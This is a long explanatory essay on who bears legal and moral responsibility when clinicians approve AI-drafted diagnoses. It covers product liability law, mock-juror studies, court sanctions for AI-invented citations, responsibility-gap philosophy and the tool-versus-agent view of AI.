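An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the patient can recover from the clinic if he proves his case against the doctor and shows that she was acting as its employee. Recovery is harder if she is an independent contractor, as many doctors in American hospitals are, although a hospital may still be liable if it led patients to believe that she worked for it.

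The clinic may also have been negligent itself. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that hospitals owe patients a direct duty to oversee everyone who practises medicine on their premises, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules. The patient has to show that the hospital knew or should have known about the problem, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. At the clinic, useful evidence would include the hourly quota, the training that doctors received on the AI, and any emails in which they complained about the pace. This claim could succeed even if the doctor did everything that a reasonable person could do in forty seconds. (Not every US state recognises it.)

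A clinic can also be liable for information that no doctor has approved. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court found the hospital trust liable for the misleading information, even though the receptionist had no medical role. If an AI gives a patient medical advice during the interview, as g-AMIE sometimes did, the clinic could face a similar claim.

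### The developer and the EU's new directive

The law on developers' liability in Europe is about to change. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985 and covers products first sold or used from 9 December 2026. Many summaries give slightly different start dates because the original text said "after 9 December 2026", which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed to "after 8 December". Member states have to write the new rules into national law. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's version covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

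The directive counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. Liability under it doesn't depend on fault, so the patient doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. He has to prove that the AI was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong draft wouldn't necessarily make a diagnostic system defective, since people don't expect it to be right every time. An older AI also isn't defective just because a better one exists. The patient would have a stronger case if tests showed that the system often left moving pain out of its notes.

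He would struggle to run such tests himself, so the directive gives him some help:

- Once he has made his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses.
- The court must also presume a defect if the AI breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
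- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. He doesn't have to explain the AI's inner workings.

The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

The clinic may itself count as the manufacturer. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, such as a hospital that builds its own intake AI. It also includes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service, which might cover a hospital that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a diagnostic system. A company that supplied a defective model as a component can also be liable. None of them can use a contract to limit what they owe the patient.

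The directive provides compensation for death, personal injury, and damage to property or data that people don't use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, so neither the house seller who lost a case because her lawyer's AI invented a precedent nor investors who relied on a faulty audit could use it. They would have to sue in contract or negligence.

It also doesn't cover a system that was already on the market, unless a later update or the AI's continued learning changes it substantially. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want them back, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough.

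### What the signature does to the claim against the developer

Under the directive, a developer can't reduce what a patient recovers by arguing that a doctor approved the draft. If a defect and a third party's act or omission together caused the harm, the developer remains liable to the patient for all of it, though national law may let the developer recover part of the money from the doctor or the clinic afterwards.

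A notice reading "a doctor must check this output" is also a weak defence. Under the directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and some misuse is foreseeable, such as misuse by a machine operator whose concentration lapses. A doctor who approves her eightieth draft of the hour without reading the transcript seems fairly similar.

The signature could still help the developer in two ways. First, it could support an argument that the AI was not defective. If the company sold it only for drafting, and linked every line of the note to the patient's own words, a court might conclude that the public is entitled to less safety from a draft than from a finished diagnosis. Second, it could help the developer dispute causation. If the doctor *had* read the transcript, noticed that the pain had moved, and sent the message anyway, the AI's omission of that fact would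 have made no difference.

A developer might also argue that the harm came from information, which is not a product under the recitals. In the *Krone* case (2021), a newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The argument is weaker for AI because the new recitals expressly treat AI system providers as manufacturers, but courts have not yet applied them to an AI's written advice.

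American law may give more weight to the professional's approval. Liability claims mostly come under state law, and courts have long hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. But under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. If courts extend that rule to diagnostic AI, a developer that adequately warned the approving doctor would usually be protected from a patient's claim of failure to warn, but not from a claim that its design was defective.

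Radiologists disagree about how to divide responsibility. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

### Jurors and rejected advice

There are too few real verdicts to tell whether an approver is legally safer following the AI or overriding it, so researchers have put hypothetical cases to members of the public.

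*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults, recruited in March 2020, judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, and higher ratings implied less liability.

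Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults in 2023, and with 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table gives the average ratings.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
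| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for the physicians' second rating, an evident misprint.)

All four groups thought accepting standard advice was more reasonable than rejecting it. For non-standard advice, both papers treat accepting and rejecting as equivalent. These ratings suggest that rejecting non-standard advice from an AI would not have protected doctors, although legal scholars had feared that following it would expose them to extra liability.

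"Equivalent" is a loose term here, because both tests allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the US adults in 2023. The penalty for rejecting *standard* advice in that group was 0.71 points, which is also within that margin. In the 2020 experiment, people rated accepting non-standard advice slightly but significantly higher than rejecting it. The 2023 difference was only 0.13 points and could easily be due to chance.

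The comparison also mixes the effect of agreeing with the AI with the effect of the dose, because a doctor who rejects standard advice gives a non-standard dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreement. For US adults in 2023, agreement added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. When the dose was non-standard, German adults gave hardly any credit for agreement (0.07 points), but German physicians gave much more (0.76). To those physicians, the AI's recommendation helped to excuse the non-standard dose.

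The American effect was much larger in 2020, when agreement added 1.22 points for either dose. People may have become less impressed by medical AI since then, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that an AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that an AI had found it. Some also learned how often the AI made mistakes. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version.

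| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and misses something in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. An AI making the same mistake didn't clearly reduce the radiologist's liability unless participants knew that the AI rarely missed anything, presumably because this made the bleed seem hard to see. In the bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false removed the added liability for disagreeing with it. Both disclosures had weaker effects in the cancer case.

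These error rates helped the defence, because a false-alarm rate of 50% makes it reasonable to dismiss an alarm. If the rate were 5%, the patient's lawyer would have as much reason to tell the jury as the defence did here. The radiologist would probably fare worse at trial, though the study doesn't show what would happen in that case.

Whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result also affected how many people sided with the patient. A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), presented 282 people with a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleed worse. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. According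 to the abstract, 106 of 142 people (about 75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice.

Mock jurors blamed the radiologist much less after a double reading, even though it produced the same wrong answer and the same injury. They may have rewarded the extra effort or the independence of the first reading, but the experiment can't show which. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality. The possible legal protection gives clinics another reason to ask doctors to judge each case before seeing the draft, whether or not this improves their diagnoses.

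### The pressure to agree

An approver with a good private reason to override an AI may therefore find it legally safer to agree. Her legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed and how likely she is to lose the resulting case. If every harmed patient sued and juries behaved like the participants in the brain-bleed experiment, a doctor who agreed with a wrong AI would lose 50% of the time, and one who rejected correct advice would lose 73% of the time.

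Suppose that agreeing with the AI carries a 6% chance of serious harm, and that overriding it based on the doctor's own information would reduce this to 5%. Overriding is better for the patient, but it raises the doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit from 3% (6% × 50%) to about 3.6% (5% × 73%). On these figures, an override is legally safer only if it cuts the chance of harm by almost a third. If making her own assessment first reduced the 73% to 53%, her risk after overriding would be about 2.7%, and overriding would be safer for her as well as better for the patient.

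The pressure to accept standard advice fades when a doctor has a strong reason to reject it. Tobia and colleagues consider a doctor who is extremely confident that standard advice will harm the patient, and conclude that the risk of harm could and should outweigh the legal advantage of accepting the advice. A doctor who has felt a patient's abdomen go rigid, for example, is in that position.

The legal pressure to approve the AI's draft also depends on which way the doctor would override it. At the clinic, overriding "treat at home" usually means calling someone in, and few patients sue over an unnecessary visit. The pressure is much greater when the AI drafts "go to the emergency department" and the doctor, having examined the patient, is confident that it is only gastroenteritis. If she is wrong, a lawyer can show the jury that the software was right. The AI's opinion may also be easy to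 find. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of what the AI marked on each image.

Doctors who respond to this by following every alarm will order more scans and tests. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says that radiologists face pressure to side with the AI because a mistaken disagreement would count against them later. He adds that unnecessary follow-up causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

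### What a recorded reason might change

None of these experiments tested whether a written reason for an override protects the doctor. It plausibly would, because the legal question is whether her decision was reasonable given what she knew. A note such as "AI advised emergency department. Abdomen soft, no guarding, two siblings with the same illness" shows that she considered the advice and had evidence the AI lacked. The patient's expert would then have to argue that this evidence was inadequate, which is harder than arguing that she ignored a warning.

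The record matters even more under German law, where the court presumes that a medically necessary step didn't happen if the provider failed to record it. A court could therefore treat a doctor who examined a patient's abdomen but didn't record it as if the examination had never happened.

A record can also hurt the clinician who wrote it. If she wrote only "patient seems anxious", the jury would see how little she had to go on. A private reason that she could only log as "confidential" would probably persuade nobody unless the court found a way to hear it. A reason added after the patient came to harm would look like an excuse, so the time of the entry matters almost as much as its content.

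### From vignettes to trials

Mock jurors read a few paragraphs alone at a computer. They don't meet an injured patient, hear experts contradict each other, or argue with 11 other people. Deliberation alone could change the results a great deal. If 12 people were drawn at random from the double-reading group, a majority would initially side with the patient about 47% of the time, compared with about 94% for the single-reading group. If juries mostly follow their initial majority, verdicts would differ between the two groups much more than individual answers do.

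Participants in the dosage experiments were also told that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing to prove in a real case. The experiments used a single cancer case, and the German physicians worked at academic hospitals and may not resemble the specialists whom courts appoint. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers on both sides settle with a likely verdict in mind. The findings are therefore poor evidence of how often a doctor would lose a malpractice case, though they are good evidence that people hold disagreement with a correct AI against her.

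### Sanctions for AI-drafted filings

Courts have much more experience with lawyers who approve AI drafts, because an invented citation is easy to prove. The judge can look it up, and doesn't need an expert to testify that a careful lawyer would have checked it.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, lawyers at the firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system. One of them used ChatGPT to find citations for two motions and didn't check them. Neither did the colleague who filed the motions or the head of their practice group, whose name was also on the filings. Some of the cited cases did not exist. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not think fines had deterred other lawyers. She spared the firm because she found it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse.

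A California case two months earlier had the opposite result. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who put the material into a brief without knowing it came from AI. Nobody at either firm checked the 27 citations. About nine were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the special master (a person the court appoints to handle part of a case), had found the brief persuasive enough to look up its authorities. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 between them but declined to sanction any individual lawyer.

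The two rulings take different sides in the old dispute over whether to punish the signer or the firm, partly because the facts differed. Butler Snow's lawyers broke the firm's policy. In *Lacey*, the error got through partly because the draft passed between firms with no sign that an AI had helped write it, so the lawyers who received it thought they were reviewing a colleague's research.

### Orders that judges withdrew

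Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix contained false quotations and misdescribed cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes in education named the wrong parties and quoted words that were not in the law.

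In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft. Both judges said the drafts had been issued before the usual review. Wingate has since required a second, independent review of every draft and printed copies of the cases it cites.

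American judges are almost completely immune from damages claims over their rulings, so a party harmed by such an order has to ask for a correction or appeal rather than sue the judge. Here that worked within days, because lawyers on the losing side read the rulings closely and reported the errors. A patient who receives the message "gastroenteritis, treat at home" has no equivalent of those lawyers to check it.

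## Whether the approver deserves the blame

A court can order a clinic's insurer to pay a patient without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. To blame someone is to judge that they acted badly, and philosophers traditionally hold that people deserve blame only if they meet two conditions. First, they must have had control over what happened, including a real chance to act differently. Someone pushed into a bystander by a crowd has no such control. Second, they must have known what they were doing or been able to find out. A host who asks about allergies, hears of none, and serves nuts to an allergic guest does not meet this condition.

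### Three doctors and three missed cases

Suppose three doctors at the clinic each approve "gastroenteritis, treat at home" for a patient who has appendicitis.

The hurried doctor has forty seconds per draft, but the transcript takes three minutes to read, so she has to decide whether to send the message without first reading the evidence behind it. She doesn't know that the pain has moved and has no time to find out, so she deserves little blame for approving this draft. She may deserve some for earlier choices, much as a drunk driver who can't brake in time is to blame for having driven at all. If she knew the pace was unsafe, she could have complained, or called in the patients she was unsure about. How much blame she deserves for staying silent depends on what she would have risked by complaining and whether anyone would have listened.

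The careless doctor has control, because she has six minutes per draft and the transcript on her screen, but she doesn't open it. She doesn't know that the pain has moved, but this excuses her only if she couldn't reasonably have found out. Her best defence is that the AI's notes are nearly always accurate, so reading transcripts seemed pointless. A rational person might skip them for that reason, but it excuses her only if skipping them also made sense for her patients. If one note in 200 leaves out a sign of something serious, finding each omission takes ten hours of reading, which seems well worth it to prevent a ruptured appendix. If it happens in one note in 20,000, finding each takes 1,000 hours, and the clinic could probably help patients more by using that time for something else. The doctor is therefore less to blame for not opening the transcript when the AI is more accurate, provided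 she has good evidence that it is.

In the earlier example of 100 patients, the careful doctor approves 83 drafts after examining the patients, and two of those 83 patients turn out to have appendicitis. She can foresee that about two will have it, but she can't tell which two. Overriding all 83 drafts would prevent 10 points of harm but cause 81. She doesn't deserve blame, although the two patients may find that hard to accept.

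The careless doctor's colleague might also ignore transcripts but, by luck, harm nobody all week because none of her patients has appendicitis. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor whose patient was injured deserves more blame than her colleague or just attracts more anger. Either way, a clinic that disciplines doctors only after an injury will overlook most of the carelessness.

### The responsibility gap

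If the hurried doctor isn't to blame, someone else may be, but Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that for some machines nobody would be. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. Normally, the user is responsible for the results of using a machine as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine malfunctions. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning while in use doesn't fit this division, because neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor.

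Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. In a footnote, he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, which is essentially what the abdominal-pain clinic does. He calls this the trivial solution and dismisses it because the program was meant for places without an expert, and anyone who could supply an expert for every machine wouldn't need the machine.

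Clinics wanted both the machine and the expert, because the machine saves the expert's time. But Matthias also observes that human supervision can be impossible for economic reasons. This describes the hurried doctor well, since the clinic has an expert but pays for only forty seconds of her attention.

The language model at a clinic usually changes only when its developer updates it, so continual learning is not the main problem there. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that gaps don't require learning machines at all. Large bureaucracies have long produced harm to which many people contributed and for which each had an excuse. AI makes this worse by adding more contributors and a step that nobody can fully explain. They distinguish four gaps:

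- In a culpability gap, people act wrongly but all have legitimate excuses, so nobody deserves blame.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to each other. Their example is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because an AI produced it.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. This can happen when decisions move from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors.
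- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

A clinic can have some of these gaps without the others. In the hurried doctor's case there is probably no culpability gap, because a manager chose the pace. There is a moral accountability gap if neither the doctor nor the developer can explain why the AI turned a moving pain into "diffuse cramps". There may also have been an active responsibility gap before anyone was hurt, if the manager assumed the developer was responsible for catching such errors and the developer assumed the doctor was.

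### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt AI because of the gap and with optimists who try to bridge it. In his view, our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, as summarised by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, accept that AI will sometimes cause harm for which nobody is to blame, but point out that bridges do too. If a bridge collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, society accepts that nobody is culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, while people still disagree about what they are for AI.

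In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn takes a middle position, finding no gap in culpability but real gaps in accountability and active responsibility. This seems about right for human approval. If a careful doctor approves a draft from a well-tested AI and the patient has an appendicitis that nobody could have spotted, that is a misfortune of a kind that happened long before AI. If a hurried doctor misses an obvious case, someone is usually to blame, but it may not be the doctor.

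The case for a culpability gap is stronger when several reasonable decisions together cause harm. Suppose the developer tested the AI thoroughly, but only on patients who wrote fluent English. The manager copied a caseload that had worked safely at another hospital, where nearly all the patients wrote fluent English. The doctor had no reason to think the notes were less reliable for patients who didn't. Each relied sensibly on someone else, but a patient who described his pain in halting English went home with appendicitis. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes shared responsibility as the solution to gaps in healthcare. Here, that could mean all three owe the patient an explanation even if none deserves blame.

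### What a signature can create

A clinic might try to close any remaining gap by having the doctor sign a statement accepting full responsibility. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed something similar for autonomous weapons. A military commander would agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did, as a condition of holding the post.

Kiener (2025), who has a different account of taking responsibility, objects that the commander's agreement to take the blame doesn't affect whether the commander deserves it. A commander who did nothing wrong doesn't deserve blame even after agreeing to it, and one who did something wrong deserves it with or without the agreement. The same is true of the doctor's signature. Signing doesn't make the careful doctor careless, and the careless doctor would deserve blame even if the clinic had never asked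 her to sign.

A signature can, however, create answerability, which is a duty to explain. Kiener compares taking on this duty to making a promise, which also creates a new obligation. Injured people have an interest in being owed an explanation, and perhaps an apology and follow-up, instead of having to hope for one. Only people involved in developing or using the AI can meaningfully take on the duty, since an apology from a stranger would mean little. Because people might not volunteer, an employer can make it a condition of the job. A doctor who became an approver on those terms would owe every patient an explanation of the drafts she approved, including the ones she had checked perfectly.

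If a doctor's signature means "I have read the transcript" and she hasn't read it, she has misled the patient and the clinic, and deserves blame for that even when the diagnosis is correct. If it means only "send this", she hasn't claimed to have read the transcript. A clinic could remove the ambiguity by stating on the screen exactly what the doctor is vouching for.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

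Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, base their 2026 account of oversight on answerability. They call it *strict* because it doesn't depend on fault, just as some criminal offences don't require proof of intention or negligence. When something goes wrong, the responsible person first owes an answer, and blame may or may not follow.

Suppose the patient asks the doctor why she sent him home. She could offer a justification, which denies that she did anything wrong: "Your symptoms made appendicitis very unlikely, and I told you to come back if the pain moved." She could offer an excuse, which admits a mistake but explains why she shouldn't be blamed for it: "I should have seen that message, but a software fault hid it from me." She could also deny that her decision caused the harm, because the appendix had already ruptured. If none of these is true, she can still acknowledge the harm and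 apologise, but it is fair to blame her. Baum and colleagues say this can happen when the approver inspects the AI's work carelessly or not at all. They add that a person still has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the AI based its conclusion on.

It may seem unfair to demand an answer from someone who could not have foreseen the harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that the opportunity can come earlier, when a person can take precautions. For example, a driver who couldn't have seen a child run into the road still had the chance to maintain the brakes.

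This reply works better for the clinic's manager than for the hurried doctor. The account is about AI agents that act over long periods under rules that one person sets beforehand, then inspects and revises. At the clinic, the manager chose the AI and set the caseload, and so had most of the chances to take precautions, while the doctor could mainly just complain. Baum and colleagues don't extend their analysis to cases like the clinic's, where several people share the oversight.

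More than one party can be responsible for the same harm, and holding one responsible doesn't make the others less so. The person who oversees an AI and the company that built it can each owe a full answer. Whom to ask first is a practical matter, but a clinic would still have to settle it. Otherwise the doctor may refer a patient to the manager, and the manager may refer him to the developer, without any of them giving him the answer they all owe him.

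### The moral crumple zone

People often blame whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

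One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them. The hurried doctor reading the AI's note is in a similar position, because she can easily mistake what the AI wrote about the pain for what the patient reported.

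Approval makes a crumple zone especially likely because it leaves a clear record. The message carries the doctor's name and the time she approved it, but no comparable record connects the rupture to a budget meeting eight months earlier where the manager raised the quota. An investigator who starts with the message will reach the doctor first and may see no reason to look further.

Defenders of strict personal responsibility would still hold the doctor to account whatever the circumstances. They have two good arguments, which resemble the justices' reasons for making a named lawyer sign court papers. First, the threat of blame motivates people to check, a concern that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share. If "the system was badly designed" always worked as an excuse, careless people would use it too. Second, victims need someone to address, and a patient can confront a doctor much more easily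 than a workflow.

The argument from motivation works for the careless doctor, who can respond to the threat of blame by opening the transcript, but not for the hurried one. In an hour when 90 drafts arrive, she has time to read only 20 transcripts at three minutes each. A harsher penalty might make her choose those 20 more wisely, but it can't give her time to read the rest. She might protect herself by calling in far more patients than necessary, or by finding another job. Reading all 90 transcripts would take four and a half hours of doctors' time, which only the manager can pay for. If the purpose of blame is to make people prevent harm, most of it should go to the manager.

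The argument about victims supports only the conclusion that a named person must owe the patient an answer. Strict answerability already provides that without calling a faultless doctor guilty. Blaming her anyway could make explanations worse, because people who expect punishment for honest mistakes have a reason to hide them.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

Research on *meaningful human control* offers a rule for telling when an approver has become a crumple zone. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and its core is that people should keep enough control over an automated system to be morally responsible for what it does. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply an ordering from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues:

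ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Being able to control something includes having the skill, information, tools and time to do so. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on an AI's recommendations. The manager formally has full authority, but may no longer be able to exercise it properly without engaging in the assessment.

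The last column of the table shows what each person at the clinic is likely to be held responsible for if investigators look only at the signature.

| | Ability | Authority | Responsibility in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried doctor | Skim the note for obvious errors | Approve or reject any draft | The whole diagnosis |
| Manager | Change the caseload, hire doctors, track missed cases | Set the caseload and the budget | Little or none for any one patient |
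| Developer | Test for omissions and correct them | Change the AI | Little or none once a doctor has approved |

The hurried doctor's row violates the ordering, because her authority and responsibility both exceed her ability. The clinic could raise her ability by giving her more time. It could reduce her authority by sending her only low-risk drafts, such as those about mild colds, that she can judge in forty seconds. Or it could narrow her responsibility so that her signature means only "I saw no warning signs in the note". The narrower signature would be more honest than the present arrangement, but it wouldn't help the patient unless somebody else became responsible for the transcript, and the ordering doesn't determine who that should be.

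It is fairer to judge a doctor by the ability she could reasonably have kept than by what she can do today. Otherwise, she could escape responsibility by letting her skills decline. The clinic has obligations here too, since a doctor who approves drafts all day may get little practice at diagnosis.

The manager meets both conditions for blame more clearly than the doctor does. He controls the caseload, and he needed no medical training to work out that 90 three-minute transcripts don't fit into an hour, so he can't excuse himself by saying that he isn't a clinician and didn't know the pace was dangerous. If he never asked how long a proper review takes, his ignorance is no better an excuse than the careless doctor's. His best excuse is that his own superiors fixed the budget and he warned them what would happen, in which case the same two conditions apply to them.

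### Less credit for the same work

Even an approver with plenty of time may get less credit for good results while remaining fully open to blame for bad ones. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued this about people who use generative AI in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023). Credit usually depends on skill and effort, much of which the AI has supplied. But carelessness can be enough to earn blame for harm, and someone can be just as careless with an AI's text as with their own.

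At the clinic, a patient whose gastroenteritis clears up at home has little reason to thank the doctor who approved a correct draft. A patient whose appendix ruptures has every reason to ask why she approved a wrong one. (Whether the AI could itself deserve any credit or blame is a separate question.)

This asymmetry between praise and blame can be fair. Lifeguards get little praise when nobody drowns, and a lot of blame if someone drowns while they are looking at their phones. They accept this as part of the job, which they can do if they have a clear view of the water. The asymmetry becomes unfair when the approver can't see the evidence, because she is then blamed for errors she had no real chance to catch.

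Approving AI drafts can discourage careful work even when the approver has time for it. A doctor who spends five minutes confirming that a draft is right produces the same result as a colleague who approves it unread, and the approval log shows only that she was slower. She can show her skill by catching a wrong draft, but a good AI makes few errors, so she rarely gets the chance unless the clinic plants wrong drafts for her to find.

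## Whether the AI is a tool or an agent

A doctor gets little credit for approving a correct draft because the AI seems to have done most of the work. Whether an AI can be said to do work depends on whether one sees it as a tool or an agent. On the *tool view*, the AI is an instrument, and the conclusion belongs wholly to the doctor who approves it. On the *agent view*, the AI takes part in the work by proposing conclusions, so approving its drafts resembles supervising a subordinate.

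### A calculator or a junior colleague

An accountant who adds up a column on a calculator doesn't share responsibility for the total with the calculator. The accountant chose the sum, typed in the figures and decided what to do with the answer. Complicated devices can be tools too. An MRI scanner builds its pictures through calculations that few radiologists could reproduce, but nobody thinks the scanner made the diagnosis. At the abdominal-pain clinic, the AI's draft has no effect until the doctor sends it. A radiologist whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described detection software in similar terms: "The human is still the gold standard. We make the final call." Treating the AI as a tool also has a practical advantage, because a doctor who accepts this view can't excuse herself by blaming the computer.

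The best argument for the agent view is that the clinic's AI collects its own information, whereas a calculator relies on its user to supply the figures. The AI chooses which questions to ask, when to stop, and which answers to put in the note. Then it forms a diagnosis and writes it up for someone to accept. A newly qualified doctor who presents a case to a senior colleague does the same things in the same order.

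The two views lead to different expectations.

| | Tool view | Agent view |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Know when the instrument fails, and check that the result is plausible | Check how the AI gathered its evidence and what it left out |
| Credit | All goes to the approver | The approver shares it with the drafter |
| Blame | The user for misuse, the maker for a malfunction | The supervisor for poor supervision, the subordinate for poor work |

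The agent view is a better guide to review. Suppose again that the AI writes "diffuse cramps" for a pain that moved to the lower right. A doctor who treats the note as an instrument reading will ask whether diffuse cramps are plausible in gastroenteritis, and because they are, she will send the message. If she treats it as a junior's account, she will want to know what the patient said. Legal ethics rules also support the agent view when they apply the duty to supervise non-lawyers to AI-assisted work as well.

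A senior doctor who corrects a junior expects the junior to apply the lesson to the next patient, but correcting an AI's draft may change only that draft, unless the developer uses the edits to improve the system. An AI's error can also affect more patients than a junior's bad habit, because every clinic that uses the same model may get the same omission.

The tool view is better for assigning blame. A hospital can ask a junior doctor to explain a misleading note, retrain them, or report them to a licensing board, and a junior who knows this has a reason to be careful. The AI has no job or licence to lose, and assigning it part of the blame would only reduce the share that falls on people who could prevent the next error. It is sensible to look first at the user and the maker, although people who take the tool view can easily overlook the manager who set the caseload.

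Neither view assigns credit quite correctly. It would be odd to praise a doctor's diagnostic skill because she approved a correct draft in forty seconds, but the AI has no obvious use for praise. An accurate record of who did what still matters, for example when the clinic needs to know whether its doctors can diagnose without help.

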